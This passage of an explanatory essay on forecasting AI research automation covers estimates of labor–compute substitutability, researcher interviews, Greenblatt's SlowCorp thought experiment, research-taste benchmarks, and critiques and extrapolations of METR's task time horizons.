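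When σ is below 1, computing power limits how much effort can grow. The labor term shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so effort can never exceed γ<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>*K*. When σ is 0, research uses labor and computing power in a fixed ratio, and labor beyond that ratio adds nothing.

The table shows how much research effort grows when labor grows but computing power doesn't. It gives the two inputs equal weight (γ = 0.5) and leaves out the parallelization penalty.

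| σ | 2 times the labor | 900 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 240 | 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 1.41 | 30 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.9 | 1.41 | 16 | 88 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Progress may still be far from stalling when σ is below 1. At 0.9, the ceiling is so high that even a million times the labor raises research effort to less than a fifth of it. The table also shows why σ is hard to learn from experience. If a company doubles its research staff, its effort rises by 46% with a σ of 2 and by 33% with a σ of 0.5, a difference that its managers could easily miss. With 900 times the labor, effort differs by a factor of 120 between the same two values.

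The result also depends on γ, the weight on computing. According to a press report that Whitfill cites, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. If those shares reflect what each input contributes, γ is about 0.59. At a σ of 1, 900 times the labor then yields 16 times the effort, rather than the 30 times that equal weights would give.

### Estimating σ from what companies buy

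Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they collected or guessed the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for research, which gave them 27 observations. They then measured the rise in computing power per employee as computing became cheaper relative to pay.

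The first version measures computing power in plain FLOP and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, if the price of computing halves relative to wages, companies use six times as much computing per employee and so spend three times as much on it for each dollar of pay. This would put AI research well inside the range where labor can replace chips.

The second version measures computing power in near-frontier experiments, calculated by dividing a company's research computing by the computing used in its training runs. The reasoning is that a company needs larger experiments to learn anything about larger models. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

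The estimates conflict because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the decade, companies shifted their spending from pay toward computing. If the relevant input is FLOPs, companies were spending more on an input that was getting cheaper, so computing must be a good substitute for labor. If it is near-frontier experiments, they were spending more on an input that was getting more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

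Whitfill and Wu note one reason to doubt the plain-FLOP version: if it were the right model, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, but it changes it greatly. The split between the two versions holds in most of their robustness checks. With only the data from 2020 onward, for example, the estimate is 1.49 for the plain-FLOP version and −0.77 for the version that allows for the size of training runs. But when they calculate the price of computing differently, the plain-FLOP estimate drops to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar, though it moves the estimate from the range with no ceiling to the range with one.

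The near-frontier version has a worse problem. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company in every year. The data therefore can't show companies trading experiments for people, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third figure is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the size of the error changed over the decade.

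Readers raised further objections when Whitfill and Wu posted the estimates online. The method assumes that companies buy each input until another dollar spent on either brings the same benefit. One commenter guessed that Anthropic would get 50% more output from doubling its researchers and only 18% more from doubling its chips, even though it spent several times as much on chips. If those guesses are right, the assumption is off by a factor of 9. Companies might be buying chips to serve customers or to prepare for automated research, and they may be able to hire only as fast as they can train new staff. Whitfill agreed that effects like these could bias the result.

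Another commenter pointed out that the data implied about $30 million of research computing at OpenAI, when the company had spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill answered that such an underestimate leaves σ unchanged as long as its size doesn't vary with prices, but should make people less confident in the estimates.

Another objection is that better software lets experiments, as well as AI labor, run on less computing power. If so, Whitfill conceded, the plain-FLOP estimate is wrong because it understates how fast the price of computing fell. The ceiling would also rise as software improves, so a σ below 1 might not stop a software intelligence explosion. But better software doesn't help if experiments have to grow in step with training runs, because it increases the effective computing power of both equally. Whitfill suggested that a company might avoid this problem by no longer increasing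 the size of its largest models.

The most important objection for human units is that the formula treats every hour of labor as the same. One commenter asked whether faster or more capable researchers could substitute for chips even if more researchers couldn't, and Whitfill agreed that the model leaves this out. Companies could vary labor only by hiring more people, so a σ estimated from hiring might be a poor guide to copies that think 50 times faster than anyone a company could hire. Whitfill also accepted that σ may not be constant, in which case progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle once σ falls below 1.

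Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest giving teams at AI companies randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. A doubling does little to distinguish between the values in the table above, so the experiment would be more informative if it used AI labor to vary the amount of labor a hundredfold.

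### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about a much larger change. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each with that employee's skills but thinking 30 times faster, which would multiply research labor by 900. In this scenario, computing power for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate, and the company gets extra chips to run the copies.

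The researchers thought that AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times faster, though they were very unsure. They gave separate estimates for a past project of their own and for AI progress as a whole. The table converts their answers into speedups:

| Researcher | One project | Progress that normally takes 3 years | 10 years | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 (30 years) |
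| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 (asked about 5 years) | – | – |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | – | – | 20 (60 years) |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | – |
| 5 | – | 3 | 5 to 10 | – |

Most of them named the time experiments take as the main limit. One said that experiments were already queued for chips, so more labor wouldn't speed things up enormously. Another expected the copies to use up the readily available improvements and then see diminishing returns unless they had more computing power. That may explain why Researcher 4's speedup shrinks from 10 to about 3 as the period gets longer. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the opposite. An interviewee who predicted a discovery on the scale of the transformer within ten years thought abundant labor would bring it sooner.

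The researchers disagreed most about how much more the copies could learn from the same chips. Their estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold, partly because some of them counted experiments on misguided questions as bugs. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from a 5% saving to a tenfold speedup. Small experiments are limited mainly by coding time, so faster programmers would help a lot. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

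Forethought found the five interviewees through its interviewers' contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviewees were also guessing about a situation nobody has seen, and the interviews took place before AI agents did much of the coding at AI companies.

The σ implied by their answers depends on the parallelization penalty assumed. With equal weights and no penalty, a speedup of 2 to 20 from 900 times the labor implies a σ between about 0.5 and 0.94, so computing sets a ceiling. But if λ is 0.55 and applies to labor and computing combined, as in Whitfill and Wu's model, the same answers imply a σ between about 0.66 and 2. The researchers may have been thinking of overcrowded teams as well as limited computing power, since one of them said that new staff might just create more work for each other. A σ taken from these interviews may therefore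 already include some of the parallelization penalty.

### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, written with Lifland's help, Greenblatt asks how much an AI company would lose if its staff were slower and fewer. He argues that it should gain at least as much if its staff became faster and more numerous to a similar degree. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

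| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | What a leading AI company gets by hiring fast | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
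| Labor (researcher-years) | 15 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| H100-years per researcher-year | 650,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AIs think 50 times faster than people. The chips would seem 50 times slower to these AIs, so Greenblatt gives AutomatedCorp a fiftieth as many chips for 50 times as long.

He guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's whole output in a tenth of a year or less. If so, going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp makes progress at least ten times faster. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp increases speed by a similar amount and staff by more, so he expects progress to become at least another ten times faster, with a best guess of 20. That is close to the top of the range in Forethought's interviews, for a scenario with more labor and better researchers, and far below the 2,500-fold increase in labor.

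The formula gives a way to test whether losses from scaling down predict gains from scaling up. Allowing for the parallelization penalties that Greenblatt assumes, labor falls about 150-fold in one direction and rises about 160-fold in the other. Suppose it is 160-fold both ways, ignore the differences in quality, and choose γ so that SlowCorp is exactly ten times slower than NormalCorp:

| σ | Weight on computing (γ) | Speedup from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp |
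|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 93 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.06 |

So someone can agree completely about SlowCorp and still expect almost no speedup from AutomatedCorp. The two jumps match only when σ is close to 1. A σ of 0.5 requires an implausibly high weight on computing, but a σ of 0.8 doesn't, and it cuts the speedup to less than threefold.

Greenblatt illustrates this objection with a wheat field, which would produce far less with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with 100 times as much. He doubts that AI research is like this. Researchers in 2025 had more than ten million times as much computing power as in 2012, and neither people nor chips became useless during that growth. He also imagines aliens who have the same chips as us but are 50 times slower. They could argue that faster researchers wouldn't help them much, and we would know they were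 wrong. He says we should expect faster researchers to help us a lot too, unless we have a specific reason to think the benefits of speed stop at human level.

In the comments, one reader replied that the limit is the number of near-frontier experiments, which didn't grow ten-million-fold, because training runs grew too. Whitfill and Wu's two versions disagree on the same point. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. A training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would let it run many experiments at nearly full size, but might mean giving up a factor of 1,000 in training compute, which he equated to a little over four years of software progress. The reader found this plausible, but doubted that researchers could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2. Another reader guessed that companies test new methods at a hundredth of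 the final scale or larger.

A separate criticism is that today's research methods suit today's ratio of people to chips, so a company suddenly given SlowCorp's ratio would flounder. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every employee and can't complete an ordinary training run in a week. If the field had developed with few people and vast numbers of chips, it would have automated more of the work and found ways to train models in a day. SlowCorp would then have lost less than a factor of ten, and the argument would predict a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. AutomatedCorp's AIs, however, would have 50 years of their own time to adapt.

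The case for a speedup of 20 therefore depends on either σ being near or above 1 or AI researchers choosing experiments better than human researchers do. The second possibility is easier to measure.

### Getting more from each experiment

"Research taste" is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes it as a multiplier on computing power, which is *K* in the formula. When σ is below 1, doubling research taste therefore doubles the ceiling. Extra headcount can only bring a company closer to that ceiling.

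*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding AI, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

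The study's main measure compares how much computing the expert and the AI need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours and the AI needs 20, the AI has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores and ignored how much computing each attempt used, they found no acceleration, with scores relative to the experts' doubling every 14.6 months throughout. If both trends continued for a year, efficiency would rise 16-fold and final scores 1.8-fold. The AIs are quickly getting faster at reaching an expert's result, but the amount by which they can exceed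 it is growing much more slowly.

Their methods also weren't new. Of 540 final submissions, most adjusted or combined published techniques, and some changed one substantially. None of these submissions or about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs introduced a new component, and the human experts didn't invent anything either.

One of the tests comes close to measuring whether more thinking can replace chips. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began predicting results and listing conditions for stopping an experiment early. It used computing power 1.38 times as efficiently, while the total cost rose 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no gain, so this is only weak evidence that more AI labor gets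 more out of the same chips.

The tasks were easier to learn from than most research at an AI company because each gave the AI a quick, reliable score. When the researchers withheld the score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts it was compared with still had the score. The multiplier also applies to experiments run one after another on a single chip, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time, not with half the chips.

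Even so, the measurement strongly affects forecasts that depend on taste. Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal trend into the AI Futures Model, a takeoff model by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. In Kokotajlo's own settings, taste doubled about every 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, while in the TasteVal trend it doubles every 4.6 points. With this one change, the probability that better taste alone would keep making AI research accelerate rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that the recent trend continues and also holds for research that uses far more chips.

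It also assumes that AIs are improving just as fast at deciding which problems to work on, which TasteVal doesn't test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where chance would be 50% and the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. The researchers' preferences could be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. But if AIs choose problems worse than people, a company that relied on them to choose could run its experiments twice as efficiently and still make slower progress.

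## Reading a task time horizon

An AI that chooses good experiments still can't do a researcher's job unless it can complete a long project. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed grading AIs by the length of the tasks they can handle. He called an AI a "t-AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-year AGI, for example, would beat most experts on most tasks even if they had a year for each one.

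METR's task time horizon turns a similar idea into a measurement. It covers a much narrower range of work, because nearly all the tasks involve software. It also sets a lower standard, because the AI only has to pass the task's test half the time, not outperform anyone.

### How METR finds the number

METR starts with a set of tasks. The set it used for most of 2026 has 228, each with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives examples from both ends of the range. A question about programming language syntax takes a person a few seconds, and fixing the control program of a four-wheeled robot takes about 30 hours.

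METR then pays people to do the tasks as fast as they can. Usually about four people try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, it counts as a four-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

Next, the AI tries every task six times, working alone from the same instructions. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve to the results:

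ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log<sub>2</sub>(*t*).

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. A better AI has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) = α/β, and the horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6, so the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold each time the task length doubles. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. A model completes some tasks far longer than its horizon and fails many shorter ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* repeats a common misreading when it describes the horizon as the length of the longest task a model can complete.

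### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. The table combines Lee's figures with METR's latest result:

| Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
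| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Best public models (November 2026, new tasks) | Up to 27 hours |

The last few rows come from a period when METR was running out of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 older models, most results stayed within the earlier margins of error. GPT-5's horizon still rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours, although the model hadn't changed. On the new suite, the horizons of models released in 2024 and 2025 doubled about every four months.

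Within weeks the new suite was nearly exhausted too, as METR acknowledged in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February. Estimating a model's horizon precisely requires tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few. Its horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May, it warned that the suite couldn't give reliable figures above 16 hours.

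Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On the update's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The one-hour horizon from March 2025 and the 27-hour horizon from November 2026 come from different tasks, so the 4.2-month doubling time calculated from those two figures may partly reflect the change in tasks.

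The update also includes work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. Models designed new tests for AIs, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but the 27-hour figure doesn't cover those tasks.

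Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with these changes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after seeing the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure is close to 24 hours, but it comes from harder tasks than the ones in the forecast, so we can't tell which of her views was better.

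### What the human hours measure

The hours in a task time horizon measure difficulty, not how long the AI works. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

A task time horizon describes a single task, so it doesn't give the total labor an AI supplies. Suppose a company gives a model with a 27-hour horizon 100 separate 27-hour tasks, and the model completes half of them. It has done 1,350 hours of human work, minus the time people spend finding out which half is good. If the company gives it 1,000 such tasks, it does ten times as much. The horizon is 27 hours in both cases, however many copies of the model the company runs.

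METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that running extra copies of a model on the same task has limited benefit. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore seldom solve more than two-thirds of these tasks, compared with 97% for five attempts that each had an independent 50% chance of success. Someone would also have to recognize the successful attempt.

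### Whose hours

METR's contractors are new to the code they work on. METR found that its own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on problems from METR's software. In the Transformer essay *Against the METR graph*, Witkin treats this as strong evidence that the human times are too long. If the same ratio held for the new tasks, a 27-hour horizon would equal 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project.

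Recordings of 50 contractors' attempts show that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten.

Other METR choices make the human times too short. METR ignores failed attempts, although someone who gives up on a task after six hours would have needed more than six to finish it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that counting failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR says that using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the human times by about 25%.

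The right human baseline depends on the question. A company deciding whether to give an unfamiliar program to a freelancer or an AI should compare the AI with the freelancer. A forecast of automated AI research should compare AI systems with the staff of an AI company, who know their own code very well.

### How often the AI has to succeed

Raising the required success rate shortens the horizon. On METR's curve, moving from 50% to 80% success halves the task length ln(4)/β times. With β at 0.6, that is 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's results fit this well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5.

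Dividing the November figure by these ratios gives a rough idea of how much the two choices matter together:

| Human baseline | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors new to the code | 27 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Staff who know the code | 1.5 to 5.4 hours | 18 to 65 minutes |

METR notes that some work isn't worth automating below 98% reliability, because mistakes are damaging or hard to spot. Extending the same curve to 98% would shrink the horizon from 27 hours to about 18 minutes, but nobody knows whether the curve holds at that level. METR estimates that measuring even a 99% horizon properly would take around 300 diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. If faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

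Errors in the human times affect the 50% and 80% horizons differently. If METR believes a task takes eight hours when it takes two, an AI that completes it looks better at long tasks than it is. Underestimates make an AI look unreliable at short tasks. In a March note, METR (2026) guessed that correcting these errors would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. That would shrink a fivefold gap between the two horizons to about threefold. METR couldn't rule out a correction of anywhere from zero to 60% for the 50% horizons.

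"80% success" also has two meanings, which *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates. It can mean that the AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, which is close to what METR calculates. Or it can mean that the AI succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length, which is usually what a manager handing out work cares about. The second meaning gives a shorter horizon, by about a factor of ten according to the post, because some tasks are much harder than their length suggests.

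### Who grades the work

Automatic scoring doesn't measure whether a colleague would accept the work. METR found that AI agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. It also rated its original tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as changing conditions or mistakes that can't be undone. Witkin points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

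No model met the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's November test on real work, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap using data OpenAI and Google released on their internal research tasks. At 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and estimated their METR horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's capability index, so some of the difference could come from estimation error. The companies' tasks and human baselines may also differ from METR's.

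If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag behind METR's graph by five doublings, or about 18 months at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A widening gap would matter more for takeoff than any fixed ratio, since every month of slower growth would add to the delay. But four months is a short period for judging a trend.

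The subject of the work can matter as much as the grading. Measured with METR's method, horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models saw poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The method doesn't work on some sets of tasks. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, didn't predict whether a model could do it. METR doesn't calculate a horizon when β is below 0.25 for most models, because human time is then too weak a predictor of whether the AI will succeed.

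### Extrapolating to a work-year

A full-time work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times 27 hours, so the horizon has to double 6.2 times to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling that takes about 22 months from November 2026, which brings us to the autumn of 2028. At the original seven months it takes about 43 months, until mid-2030. The same calculation works for other targets:

| Target | Hours | Doublings from 27 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
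|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 167 | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| One work-year | 2,000 | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |
| 125 work-years | 250,000 | 13.2 | 47 | 92 |

Changing the starting horizon affects the result less than one might expect. If we start from 5.4 hours, because we require 80% reliability or compare the AI with a more experienced human, a work-year is 2.3 doublings further away. That adds eight months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower one. To delay the result as much as switching from a 3.6-month to a seven-month doubling time does, we would have to cut the starting horizon almost 60-fold.

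The correction for experienced staff probably overstates the delay. A contractor who works on a project for a year stops being a newcomer after the first few weeks, so the advantage of knowing the code in advance should shrink as tasks get longer. A year's work for a contractor might then be eight or ten months' work for an insider, rather than one month's.

All these figures assume that the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a work-year in 17 months and become infinite after three years. If each took 10% longer, the horizon would reach a work-year in 29 months.

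An AI could plausibly have an infinite time horizon. People can keep a project going for decades, and METR accepts that there is a good argument that an AI with fully general abilities would have no limit on task length. Such an AI would succeed about as often on longer tasks as on shorter ones. Time horizons would have to start growing faster than exponentially before AI reached that point, and METR's data provide little evidence about when this might happen.

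*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits three kinds of curve to the measurements. A straight exponential trend reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. A curve that bends upward reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029. The third curve falls between the other two. The gap between the earliest and latest dates is about ten months for a one-month horizon and more than two and a half years for a 125-year horizon.

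### When a horizon counts as automated research

A forecaster still has to decide how long a horizon an AI would need to take over research. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, makes this choice explicit in the AI Futures Model, the takeoff model that Jaffe and Sherburn used. The model extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for an "Automated Coder", an AI that can do all the coding at an AI company. It then estimates how much such an AI would speed up the remaining research.

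The date depends heavily on how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. METR reports that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. The choice of target matters less on a faster trend. In the table above, raising the target from one work-year to 125 adds about two years at the faster pace and four at the slower one.

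It's hard to say what either target means. Every task in METR's suite is self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve other people. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or could do the whole project with no human contact. Its older tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human, so they don't show which is true. A 125-year task can't be one person's work, and METR excludes jobs that a team can easily split up.

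Researchers also won't be able to check much of the extrapolation by timing people. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and experienced programmers might have to leave their jobs to do it. At the same rate, one attempt at a 2,000-hour task would cost $100,000 and take a year, by which time the models would be several generations old.

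METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work an AI can take over. The AI may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Estimating how much a given horizon speeds up a researcher requires separate evidence about how people spend their time when working with AI.

The Automated Coder is also defined only by its coding ability. An AI that could write any program a person could write in a year might still choose bad research questions or design useless tests, as the models did in METR's November exercise. An estimate based on coding tasks is therefore best suited to predicting when coding will stop holding research back, which could be well before AI can do research alone.

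### Arguments over the graph

Witkin thinks METR's graph has too many faults to be worth saving, including some in the data behind the original version. Of the 35 groups of tasks that Witkin could identify in the largest component of that data, 11 had published solutions and another ten were public without solutions, so models might have seen them in training. METR timed about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people it found through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, so Witkin argues that most people earned more by working slowly.

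A common reply is that these faults affect the height of the line but not its slope. If every human time is five times too long, every horizon is too, and the doubling time is unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors aren't uniform. A specialist might do a long task in a fraction of the contractors' time but save little on a short one. The long tasks would then be much shorter than METR believes, and progress would be slower.

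ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published in November 2026, supports METR's estimate of the doubling time. Allowing for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times never changed it by more than 10%. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data. The horizons themselves were less certain. They would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

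METR argues that because its tasks range over a factor of about 10,000 in length, an error that grows with length can't change the slope of the trend very much. A ten-thousandfold increase is 13.3 doublings. If METR overestimates the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the increase is only 12.3 doublings, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 7.6 months.

The same error distorts a recent trend more, because growth from one hour to 27 hours is only 4.8 doublings. Over those 20 months, that gives a doubling time of 4.2 months. Removing one doubling, for a twofold error, raises it to 5.3 months, and removing 2.3, for a fivefold error, raises it to 8.2. The long tasks also have the fewest human completion times, and METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that errors there could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. So the evidence that horizons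 have grown exponentially is much stronger than the evidence that they now double every 3.6 months rather than every five or six.

Some of Witkin's other complaints matter less now because METR has replaced or added many tasks since the original paper. The complaint about realism still applies to the 27-hour figure, which covers only tasks with checkable answers. A reader of the essay suggested that critics predict how much the trend will fail to carry over to other work, so that someone can test the prediction. METR had done part of this in 2025, when it found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons.

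Another criticism is that even accurate test results can show only that one model is more capable than another, not how much more. Getting six questions right instead of four doesn't make someone 50% better at math. Measuring in hours doesn't solve this, because a model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. If it were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours to Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it. On Epoch AI's capability index, much of the same progress looks closer to a straight line, and we can't tell from the test results which shape is right.

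Nguyen and Fithian found that tenfold increases in the time horizon aren't all equally difficult, so the hours fall somewhere between a ranking and a true scale. Human time predicts fairly well how hard a task is for AI, except between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty changes little. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The choice of scale, whether hours, logarithms of hours or index points, affects forecasts but not the date an AI first managed some kind of work. A forecaster who extends a trend has to pick a scale on which it will stay straight. If the logarithm of the horizon keeps rising at its current pace, the horizon will reach a work-year, or 2,000 hours, in 22 months. If the horizon instead gained 15 hours every nine months, as it did between February and November 2026, reaching 2,000 hours would take about a century.

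## Turning measured productivity gains into a rate of AI progress

People still direct AI research, so for now takeoff depends on how much faster they work with AI's help. Companies and evaluators have begun to measure this uplift, usually reporting it as "x times faster". This figure can refer to the time one task takes, the output of one person, a company's total research labor, or the pace at which its models improve.

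### How an eightfold gain shrinks

Suppose an AI tool lets researchers write code eight times as fast, and they used to spend half their time coding. If they keep doing the same mix of work, it takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the time, so each of them gets 1.8 times as much done. They can do better by writing more code than before, now that it is cheap. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, models this with the formula

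output per researcher = code<sup>β</sup> × other work<sup>1−β</sup>,

where β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. With β at one half, eight times the code and no more of anything else gives √8, or 2.8 times the output.

If the company has the same number of researchers as before, its total research labor also rises 2.8-fold. But research needs experiments too. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which is the production function with σ equal to 1, is

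pace of software research = labor<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power for experiments<sup>0.45</sup>.

With the same chips, 2.8 times the labor makes software research 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which the coding tool doesn't speed up. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 1.8 + 1/3 ≈ 1.5 times as fast.

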